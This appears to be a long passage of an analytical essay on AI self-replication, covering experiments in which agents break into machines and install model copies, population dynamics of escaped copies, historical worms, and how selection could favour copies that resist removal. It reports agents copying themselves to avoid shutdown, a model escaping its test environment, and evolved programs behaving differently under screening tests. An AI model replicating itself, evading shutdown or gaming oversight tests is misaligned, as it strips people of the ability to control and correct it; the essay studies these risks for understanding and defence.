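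OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their stronger models could do only a few of the key tasks in self-replication. Pan and colleagues think the agent program may explain part of the difference in results. Their program made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. They complain that the companies did not describe their programs in enough detail for anyone to check this explanation.

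The tasks were also different. Pan and colleagues gave the agent access to a virtual device on their own server, and it did not have to earn money, break into anything or hide. This is routine work for a capable programmer, and it's not very surprising that models trained on a lot of programming material could do it too. Still, the experiment shows that by early 2025 installing a copy was no longer a serious obstacle for mid-sized models, at least when they already had access to the machine.

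Pan and colleagues then made the task harder by removing some of the software from the target device, restricting its network connection and leaving it short of disk space. At least one agent still succeeded. In other variants, one agent copied itself after discovering that people intended to shut it down, and another that had been told to avoid termination did so. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

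Unfamiliar hardware is another difficulty, because a model that runs on one type of processor may need different software on another. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with only nine billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. According to Tom's Hardware, the hardware included Apple computers, a gaming PC and several kinds of data-centre processor. Ordinary worms have trouble with unfamiliar hardware because their programmers must prepare them for each kind of machine in advance.

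### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues removed the biggest advantage that the Fudan set-up gave the agent by making it break into the new machine first. In each run, an agent on one computer had to find an application on a second computer, exploit a flaw in it and obtain login details. It then had to copy the weights and the agent program across and start the new model. The run counted as a success if the new model responded to requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, with 22 versions of the prompt and no human help during a run.

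| Model that did the copying | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
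| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, going by the models' release dates, and is far too large to be chance. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one expert, Casanova-Mazet, as saying "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". Qwen's models also improved, from no working copies with Qwen3.5-35B to working copies in 13% of runs with its successor of the same size.

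But Claude and GPT did not copy themselves in these runs. Their weights are on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. If Opus 4.6 started a chain of copies this way, the first step would succeed 81% of the time, but the copy would be Qwen, which would be much worse at making the next one. Air and colleagues present the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take the 81% as the rate at which Claude copies itself.

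Success rates are also lower when refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a copy in only 7% of all of them, and GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what the models can do. It also makes sense for open-weight models because people can train the refusals away. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI developers and governments, said of its joint work with a safety nonprofit that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

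The agents usually failed after they had broken in. Qwen3.5-122B got full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It then had to pass the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26% of runs. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81% of runs but finished a copy in just 13%. Most of these failures are ordinary mistakes in a long job, which tend to become rarer as models improve.

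The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy, starting from saved versions of successful copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second machine and 6% at the third. Each machine had a different flaw. In a more realistic demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped it.

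If each step worked a third of the time, as the first did in the main tests, three in a row would succeed only about once in 27 attempts. The chain is therefore good evidence that a copy can make further copies, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. A replicator could make up for a low success rate by trying many targets, and failed attempts carried no penalty in the experiment. On a network with alert defenders, a clumsy attempt might reveal the copy that made it.

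Critics can reasonably object that the researchers made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw, which the researchers had planted, and no further defences. They instructed the agent to exploit the target and copy itself. They also made the next target appear under the same name each time, so the agent never had to search the Internet for a suitable machine. In the chain across continents, every target had a data-centre processor powerful enough to run the model, which most machines on the Internet don't have.

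Air and colleagues reply that they were measuring whether models can replicate, not whether they try to without instructions. They add that the flaws are of types common in real software. They also mention an incident in which Mythos, an Anthropic model, exploited real flaws it had found and escaped from its test environment, though it did not copy its weights. So models can break out without a planted flaw, but nobody has shown one in the wild doing that and then completing the rest of the chain.

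The explicit instructions seem a less serious problem than the planted flaws, because someone who wanted to release a replicator would give it instructions too. In the chain across continents, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so one person's instruction could stay in effect long after they lost interest.

A worm that runs on stolen computing power appeared the following month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter (*Import AI 467*) that researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow built the prototype, which uses an open-weight model to break into computers. It then runs the model on those computers' graphics processors to work out how to infect more.

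Clark calls the result a "persistent, self-sufficient virus". The Toronto design needs no money or account with an AI company because it gets its computing power from the machines it breaks into. This meets only one of the conditions for a self-sustaining population. The virus still depends on machines with good graphics processors, which are scarcer and usually better guarded than household devices.

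While success rates were rising, AI companies were giving replication less weight in their safety rules. In 2024 METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a category for research, so the ability no longer delays a release.

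There is a decent case for not relying on self-replication tests. An agent that can copy itself isn't necessarily able to do great damage, and it would probably control only a tiny share of the world's processors. But the test is a convenient way to rule out several other kinds of trouble, because a model that clearly can't replicate is unlikely to cause them. It becomes less convenient once models can replicate, which may be part of why companies stopped relying on it.

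### Fifteen television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto experiments leave open whether a replicator could live on the poorly protected devices in people's homes. Zhou and Freeman addressed this question in October 2026 with separate experiments, each on one part of the problem. Much of the argument about their study comes from reading these experiments as a single demonstration.

Experimenters tried to run a model with 26 billion parameters on hardware far too small for it, splitting it across 15 connected off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is often a little shorter than a word, so this is perhaps one word every three or four seconds. Each box had four gigabytes of memory, which is more than many cheap ones have.

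Another experiment tested whether a model could spread through a network of eight virtual Android devices, starting with an agent on one of them. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 is much too large for the virtual devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached, rather than copying itself. The devices also let anyone connect without a password.

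None of the other open-weight models could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The researchers had given the smaller models a way to ask a larger one for help, but the models didn't use it well. Every model that could do the whole job was therefore too large for the devices.

Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close quickly. They project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's current ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and say small replicators "may be possible soon after". The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one measure of general ability.

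Small models have been catching up with older large ones, so it's plausible that a model of that size will soon reach GLM-5.2's score on a general index. It is less clear that a model with the same score would be as good at spreading. Even if it were, it would only have matched GLM-5.2 on a simplified test with unlocked devices. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound for this reason, and quotes their admission that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

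Outside reactions were mixed. Geo News quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He is right about the present, since the study doesn't show a replicator that could survive today. But the study's main claim is about how soon one could exist, which he doesn't address in these remarks.

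Canal's date is close to Anthropic's. He told Engadget that he would have expected to worry about this from around the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility, but said "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", according to Geo News. Anthropic had a commercial interest in attention, as it filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards. Canal doubts that this was the motive and thinks AI companies are more likely to be worried about reckless competitors.

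Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers. He told Engadget that the break-in in Anthropic's test was trivial and that the term "self-replicating" is somewhat misleading. Unlike a worm, which puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, a model split across 15 machines has no complete copy on any of them.

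Bailey expects a real AI network to put only a small program on most devices and to control those programs from elsewhere in the network. Such a network could still be a replicator, but the machines would reproduce as a group, as Barricelli's cooperating numbers did.

Bailey also questions how much of this is new. Mirai already ran on many types of device, but its developers had to do some work for each new type. An AI agent could do that work instead, which Bailey thinks would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" more than it would create new kinds of attack. Making attacks less work can still be a large change, particularly for the many obscure devices that criminals have not found worth attacking.

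Slow copying is another weakness. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, at the measured rate, a nine-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new television box, and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours. Ordinary malware needs seconds. According to the Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic replied that a slow network could still grow if hijacked devices infected enough others.

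Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work even at the fastest rate. The elapsed time could be much shorter, because each new copy would share the work. Starting from one copy, a population needs only 21 doublings to pass two million. At one doubling every four days, this would take 12 weeks if nobody removed any copies and there were always more suitable devices to find. Those are very big assumptions, and how a population behaves when they fail is a separate question from whether one agent can make a copy.

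The estimates may also be too high once an agent has succeeded on a given type of device. Engadget reports that copies of a model in Anthropic's tests could pass notes to their successors, which helped later copies get better at setting up a model. An agent that had spent two days working out how to use a device could presumably write down the method, or turn it into an ordinary script that runs in seconds. Tom's Hardware considers this kind of hybrid a real concern, with conventional code handling routine steps and a model handling unexpected problems.

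Bailey says that a truly changeable AI worm would have to retrain its own model, which Anthropic did not attempt. But the notes seem to allow at least modest changes without retraining, because they alter what a later copy does and that copy can pass them on.

### Persistence

Researchers have tested the last requirement, persistence, much less thoroughly than the others. A copy that works for an hour after installation may fail when the machine restarts, the owner changes a password, payment for the server is due or somebody notices an unfamiliar program. To persist, the agent has to recover from these events or copy itself faster than they destroy its copies. Von Neumann's design and most experiments since then have left this problem out.

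AISI's tests included persistence. In one task, models had to follow a fixed specification to build a system for directing a network of machines. Other tasks involved keeping access to computing power. The models did poorly and struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments from scratch. Those models are now well over a year old, and the improvement in the other requirements suggests that newer ones would do better. It is hard to guess how much better, because an agent trying to persist is partly competing with people who respond to what it does.

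The whole-chain experiments provide little evidence about that contest. Pan and colleagues ended each trial when the agent reported that it had finished or when its time ran out. Air and colleagues' longest chain lasted less than three hours and met no resistance. In Anthropic's test, nobody tried to take back the eight virtual devices. An experiment with defenders would be far more informative than a higher success rate on undefended targets.

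Splitting a model across many weak devices makes persistence even harder. Suppose a model needs all 15 of its television boxes, and each is independently available 99% of the time. The model then works about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86). If people switch their boxes off more often, so that each is available 95% of the time, the model works less than half the time. A careful design could include spare boxes, but these require more break-ins and produce more traffic.

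Data centres offer steadier machines, and an agent that got into one would not need to split itself up. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Zhou and Freeman on several forms a replicator might take, including a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, a much faster model that breaks into data centres, and one that cheats people out of computing credits.

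These forms would fail for different reasons. The slime mould might go unnoticed for a long time because it uses devices that nobody maintains, but it would have very little capacity to think or repair itself. A replicator in data centres would have plenty of capacity, but skilled staff would be looking for it and customers would complain about the bill. An agent that ran on credits would not need to break into computers, but it could lose everything if one company closed its accounts. An agent that could switch between these forms would be much harder to cut off from the resources it needs, and no experiment so far has come close to testing one.

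## When a population of copies grows, dies out or comes back

An agent that copies itself every two days and lasts a week leaves 3.5 copies on average. One that copies itself every hour but lasts only thirty minutes leaves half a copy on average, so its line is dying out even though it copies itself much faster. This average is the reproduction number, R, which equals the rate of successful copying multiplied by the average survival time. Defenders can lower R by making new copies harder to set up or by removing existing copies sooner.

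R depends on the surroundings as well as the program. The same agent could have an R of 3 among neglected home devices and 0.2 in a well-run company network. It would then persist on the home devices no matter how well the company defended its network.

### The odds for a small population

If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before. At R = 0.9, a thousand copies shrink to an average of less than one after 66 generations. If R is exactly 1, the average stays level, but the actual number drifts up and down until it eventually reaches zero and stays there. For a large population, that could take a very long time.

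An R above 1 doesn't guarantee survival, because R is only an average. At R = 1.5, some copies make four successors and others make none. If every copy lasts equally long and makes successors at random moments, at a steady average rate, the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, and 22% of copies have none (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). Other lines survive the first generation but die out later.

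Let q be the chance that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. If the copy has k successors, its line ends only if all k of their lines end, which has probability q^k. Averaging this over every possible k gives q = exp(R(q − 1)). When R is above 1, the equation has a solution below 1, which is the extinction chance.

The chance of extinction rises to 1/R if each copy faces the same risk of removal every hour, regardless of its age, instead of all copies having equal lifetimes. Many copies then disappear before they reproduce, while a few last long enough to make many successors.

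| R | One line dies out (equal lifetimes) | Ten lines all die out (equal lifetimes) | One line dies out (random removal) | Ten lines all die out (random removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.0002 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

A single escaped copy therefore has a fair chance of dying out on its own, even in suitable conditions, though ten copies are much less likely to all die out by chance. Because chance can end a release, one that dies out is poor evidence that the next will too.

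The figures for ten lines assume that the lines fail independently. Ten agents that all depend on one company's model could die out within hours if the company closed their accounts, however high their R had been.

### A clean-up that removes 99.9%

Suppose a replicator has reached a million copies and a worldwide effort removes 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 copies need only about ten doublings to become a million again (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At one doubling every four days, that takes about six weeks.

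Removing 99.99% of a million copies leaves 100, which need a little over 13 doublings to return to a million. Each further tenfold reduction adds only about 3.3 doublings to the recovery, and the last copies are presumably the hardest to find. Chance alone is unlikely to wipe out the survivors until only a handful remain.

A one-off clean-up lowers the number of copies but does not change R. To stop the population from growing back, defenders have to change something permanently, such as fixing the flaw that let the copies in. If R is 2, they must prevent at least half of the copying that would otherwise succeed. In general the share is 1 − 1/R, so at R = 5 it is 80%. The survivors may also be harder to remove than the original population if they survived because of traits they pass on.

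### Code Red runs out of targets

No population can keep doubling forever. Two worms from the early 2000s provide good measurements of what happens when a replicator reaches its limits.

Code Red infected Microsoft web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in June 2001. The first version appeared in July, but it spread slowly and did little damage. A bug made every copy start its random number generator from the same value, so every copy tried the same list of addresses and mostly found machines that were already infected or immune.

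A version without the bug began spreading on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red* that it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. The two versions were almost identical apart from the random numbers.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to this outbreak. K is the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start, and a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected. As a rises, more of the worm's attempts land on machines that already have it, so each copy's rate falls from K to K(1 − a). The infected share then grows according to the logistic equation:

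da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

The number of copies grows exponentially at first, then levels off as targets run out, forming an S-shaped curve. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8. At that rate, the worm needs about five hours to go from 1% of vulnerable machines to 99%. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before midnight, the time the worm was programmed to stop spreading.

In the model, an infected machine stays infected, but restarting real machines cleared Code Red. The machines remained vulnerable, though, and many were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. When cleaned machines can be reinfected, the population settles at the point where each copy just replaces itself. This happens when R(1 − a) = 1, so at R = 2 half of the vulnerable machines are infected at any given time. Restarting machines lowers this level but doesn't end the outbreak unless it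 brings R below 1. Patching removes machines from the supply of targets.

### Code Red comes back

The Code Red worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. If every copy had stopped, people could have eliminated the worm by restarting the infected machines during the pause. But some computers had their clocks set wrong, and Staniford and colleagues report that the copies on them kept spreading. On 1 August the worm began spreading widely again and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight.

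This time K was only about 0.7. The worm was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of what it had been. Moore and colleagues surveyed 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day and found less progress in patching. The share with the patch had been rising by about 1.5% a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage, and had reached only 32% when the worm came back. It then rose to 64%. The survey is more direct evidence about patching, since K also falls if networks block the worm's traffic.

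Even at the lower K, with each copy infecting 0.7 machines an hour, R would fall below 1 only if copies survived for less than about 86 minutes on average, and nobody was cleaning machines that quickly. When Staniford and colleagues wrote, they were still seeing a resurgence every month and couldn't explain why each was stronger than the last.

The number of active copies of the worm also followed a daily cycle. In each time zone, it rose sharply at around eight in the morning and fell in the evening as people switched off their computers. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of these computers were office machines whose users did not know they were running a web server. Someone who saw only the evening figures could have thought the outbreak was ending.

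The infected computers were also hard to count, because internet providers often give a customer's computer a new address, so one machine could appear many times. In the first half of August, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes. A running total of addresses would have overstated the population about fourteenfold, and it would have kept rising even if the population had been shrinking.

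### Slammer runs out of bandwidth

The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, copied itself far faster than people could respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Code Red, an earlier worm, had taken 37 minutes to double. Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single small packet of data and could send the next copy without waiting for a reply, whereas Code Red spent most of its time waiting.

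The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. One copy would reach that number in about 16 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds per doubling would take less than two and a half minutes. Growth followed the logistic curve closely at first, but then slowed abruptly because the copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks they needed. Even so, the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

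Many network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did almost nothing to limit infections, since nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act in time. They also warned that a worm that fell silent after its first ten minutes might have stayed on many machines undetected.

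A silent copy makes no successors, but it may last much longer than a noisy one. A replicator that switched between being silent and noisy could therefore have a higher R than one that copied itself as fast as possible. Its copies could also be hard to count.

### Resupply

The machines with wrong clocks were a small reservoir that restarted Code Red after most copies had stopped. A reservoir can also keep a population going indefinitely when R is below 1.

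Suppose R is 0.9 and five new copies arrive from outside in every generation. If there are N copies now, the next generation has 0.9N + 5 on average. The population stops changing when N = 0.9N + 5, which gives N = 50. A population of 1,000 would fall towards 50 and stay there, and one that started at zero would rise to the same level.

The new arrivals could come from a careless company whose agents keep escaping, an enthusiast who starts another copy whenever the last one dies, or a badly defended network where R is above 1. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves more generally that unauthorised lines can accumulate even if each one dies out, provided a growing authorised population keeps producing them.

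If defenders remove all 50 copies but leave the source alone, more than 30 will be back within ten generations. Closing the source without removing anything works better, because the population then halves about every seven generations and eventually disappears. If more efficient removal lowers R to 0.5, the same source supports only ten copies. But no amount of removal can keep the population at zero while new copies keep arriving.

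A population could hold steady at 50 copies because the copies were replacing themselves or because somebody kept adding new ones. To tell which was happening, investigators would need to find out where each copy came from, perhaps from logs or from differences between the copies' files.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade Research, whose agents broke into prepared machines and installed working models on them, also built a public simulator that uses the copying times and success rates from those experiments to project how the copies would multiply. It assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In one scenario, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

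A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time (Opus 4.6's success rate), and nobody removes any copies. The population then multiplies by 1.81 in each round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300. The simulator may work differently, but the calculation makes it easy to see how much the result depends on each assumption.

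| Success rate per attempt | Minutes per attempt | Removals | Average number of copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 45 | None | 13,300 |
| 81% | 30 | None | 1.5 million |
| 81% | 60 | None | 1,200 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 45 | None | 96 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third machine) | 45 | None | 2.5 |
| 81% | 45 | Half of all copies after each round | 0.2 |

The projected population after twelve hours varies more than a thousandfold across the range of measured copying times. The success rate matters even more. Qwen would take over the copying from Opus 4.6 after the first step. If it succeeded only 6% of the time, as it did on the third machine in Palisade's tests, the population would barely double.

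The assumption of an unlimited supply of targets is harder to accept. In the Opus experiments, each copy of Qwen needed two H100 data-centre processors, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 of them. Air and colleagues put the rental price of a pair at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the population would occupy equipment that rents for at least $65,000 an hour, and the equipment's owners would probably notice. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test this.

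Palisade's researchers call the figure an upper limit, not a realistic baseline, according to The Decoder. It's a fair illustration of how quickly doubling increases a population. But nobody can work out R from it, because R depends on how long copies survive, and in this scenario they all survive.

### How long would a copy last?

Nobody has measured how long an AI agent survives when people are actively trying to remove it. The closest estimate comes from Air and colleagues, who cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. They argue that agents which copy themselves in under an hour would spread faster than people could respond. If a copy lasted ten days and kept copying itself at the rate seen in the simulator, its R would be about 260.

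This is almost certainly too high, partly because targets would run out. The ten-day figure also comes from ordinary intrusions, in which the attackers often take care to stay quiet. A large language model is more conspicuous because it occupies processors and transfers large files. But Air and colleagues point out that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and detecting a copy is only the first step towards removing it.

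Research on computer worms gives a much shorter figure. CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego, considered 24 hours a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response, which includes noticing the activity, telling others about it and starting to block it. This figure is also an imperfect guide, because blocking a worm's traffic prevents new infections but doesn't remove existing copies.

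The choice between one day and ten could decide whether a release takes hold. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* gives a rough idea of how fast an agent copies itself when it has to work out how to get into each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues ran an AI-driven worm, built at the University of Toronto, 15 times on a closed test network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

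Growing from one copy to about 21 in a week takes a little over four doublings, or one every 38 hours. At this pace, a single copy would probably not have doubled in the twelve hours of Palisade's scenario. The worm may have spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of machines, so 38 hours is only a rough average.

The same growth means that each copy made an average of about 0.44 successful copies per day. If defenders removed each copy after an average of one day, R would be 0.44 and the worm would die out. If copies lasted ten days, R would be 4.4 and the worm would spread until it ran short of machines. The number of copies would hold steady if they lasted a little over two days. But the test network had no defenders, and Guan and colleagues had deliberately given its machines common weaknesses, so the copying rate on a real network could be much lower. It could also be higher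 with a better model.

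## What selection does to a population nobody controls

A population's R is an average over copies that may differ. One copy of an agent might keep better notes, attract less attention or run on cheaper hardware, and so make more copies of itself than the others do. If its copies inherit the difference, they will make up more and more of the population, and R will rise even though nobody has improved the program.

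### From 1% to half

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than the ordinary type. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after n generations it is 1.1ⁿ/99. The variant reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which takes about 48 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48). It reaches 99% after about 48 more.

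| Extra copies per generation | Generations from 1% to half | Time, at one generation every four days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 5 years |
| 10% | 48 | 6 months |
| 50% | 11 | 6 weeks |
| 100% | 7 | 4 weeks |

These figures are the same whether the whole population is growing, steady or shrinking, because they depend only on the ratio between the two types.

A new variant usually begins as a single copy, though, so its line may die out by chance despite its advantage. If ordinary copies have an R of 1 and the variant has an R of 1.1, the extinction equation for copies with equal lifetimes gives the variant's line an 82% chance of dying out. A small improvement may therefore have to arise several times before it spreads.

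Removal can change a population much faster than a 10% advantage does. Suppose that 10,000 copies in a population of a million are resistant, meaning that they have an inherited trait that makes them harder to find. A clean-up that removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the resistant ones leaves 990 ordinary copies and 1,000 resistant ones, which raises the resistant share from 1% to about half in a single step. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions, an identical clean-up will leave about 51,000 survivors, compared with about 2,000 the first time.

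*Evolvable AI* (2026), by virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and evolutionary theorist Eörs Szathmáry, argues that AI systems could evolve beyond human control. One of its main warnings is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The three researchers compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

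Removal favours resistant copies only if copies differ in how well they resist and pass that difference on. A method that works equally well on every copy, such as replacing all the hardware in a building, creates little selection for resistance. Methods that search for a recognisable file or traffic pattern create more, because a copy can escape them by changing its file or traffic.

Selection can also rescue a population that would otherwise die out. A thousand copies with an R of 0.9 will make about 9,000 more before the last one disappears. If one new copy in a thousand changes in a way that raises its R to 1.2, there will be about nine such variants. Each has a 31% chance of founding a lasting line, so the chance that at least one succeeds is over 90%. If only one new copy in a million changes this way, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Nobody knows the real rate for AI agents, so we can't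 assume that a large population will die out just because its R is slightly below 1.

### Traits nobody asked for

Two lines of agents might have instructions that differ by one sentence. When money runs low, agents in one line ask the person who started them what to do, while those in the other first open a second account. The agents that ask often stop running because nobody answers. The others last longer and leave more copies, so eventually most of the population opens second accounts. This can happen without anyone preferring it and without the agents having any wish to survive. The instruction to open a second account may have entered their files as an ordinary tip for keeping a website online.

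A trait can spread without being useful if it is stored in the same file as a useful one. A population descended from one successful agent would inherit that agent's odd habits along with its useful ones.

Selection does not always produce cleverer replicators. The parasites in Tierra succeeded partly because they had lost the code for copying. If a short script can do most of the spreading that a large language model does, with a tiny fraction of the resources, a population might become better at spreading and worse at everything else. Müller and colleagues give the rabies virus as a biological example. It manipulates mammals despite being extremely simple, according to the release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

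Evidence about unwanted traits comes from Avida, a research system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, each program has its own protected memory and earns extra processing time for carrying out logic tasks, which lets it copy itself faster.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, but faster copying was interfering. He made the system pause at every mutation and test the mutant in isolation. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, as he expected, and then started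 to rise again.

The test had been giving every organism the same inputs, which differed from those in the main population. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs and to copy quickly otherwise. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, which helped but did not stop the increase. Some organisms then evolved to do the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

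These organisms were short programs with no understanding of tests or of Ofria. Deleting every organism that behaved badly in the test left those that behaved badly only outside it, which is enough to explain the result. This is an anecdote about one system, but the mechanism is simple and should work wherever a screening test differs detectably from real conditions and the systems being screened vary in how they respond to the difference.

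AI agents already have some of the variation this would need. In the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests, some models recognised that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Because the ability to recognise a test would not have to evolve first, as it did in Avida, selection would only have to favour agents that used it to pass the test.

Avida is much weaker evidence of how fast selection would change AI agents. Its populations can run for thousands of generations, whereas the longest chain of copies made by the University of Toronto's AI-driven worm was seven generations. In that time, a variant with a 10% reproductive advantage would grow from 1% of the population to just under 2%. For selection to have a large effect, a population of AI agents would have to last much longer than one has in any experiment so far, or change in larger steps than random mutation usually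 allows.

### What an AI agent can pass on

Biological variation comes largely from mistakes in copying. Computers make very few such mistakes, so a thousand copies of a model's weights will normally be identical. Selection only works on differences, which have to come from something other than copying errors.

Many parts of an AI system could vary and be inherited. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues treat weights, adapters and model merges as hereditary material. An adapter is a small file of adjustments that changes a model's behaviour without replacing its weights, and a merge combines the weights of several models into a new one. Agents that replicate by copying their personality and memory files could also differ in their instructions, notes, tools and underlying model. Text is by far the easiest to change, since an agent can edit its own notes but usually needs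 expensive hardware to retrain its weights.

An agent can also pass on what it has learned, which is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin imagined. The successor notes in Anthropic's experiments are a modest example. Müller and colleagues expect such inheritance to make AI evolution much faster than biological evolution. They also note that bacteria can acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of relying on mutation. An AI agent could add public code to itself in a similar way. The biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), says their idea is that a language model could identify what it needs to survive, then find the code and add it.

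That could save hundreds of generations. But selection can build on a trait only if it is inherited reliably. A variant with a 10% advantage will spread from small numbers only if at least 91% of its copies inherit the trait intact, because 1.1 × 0.91 is just above 1. An agent that rewrites its notes after every job could easily fall below this threshold. An agent may also draw the wrong lesson from an experience and pass the mistake to all its successors. The most evolvable agents would probably change a little at a time and keep an accurate record.

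### Breeders and ecosystems

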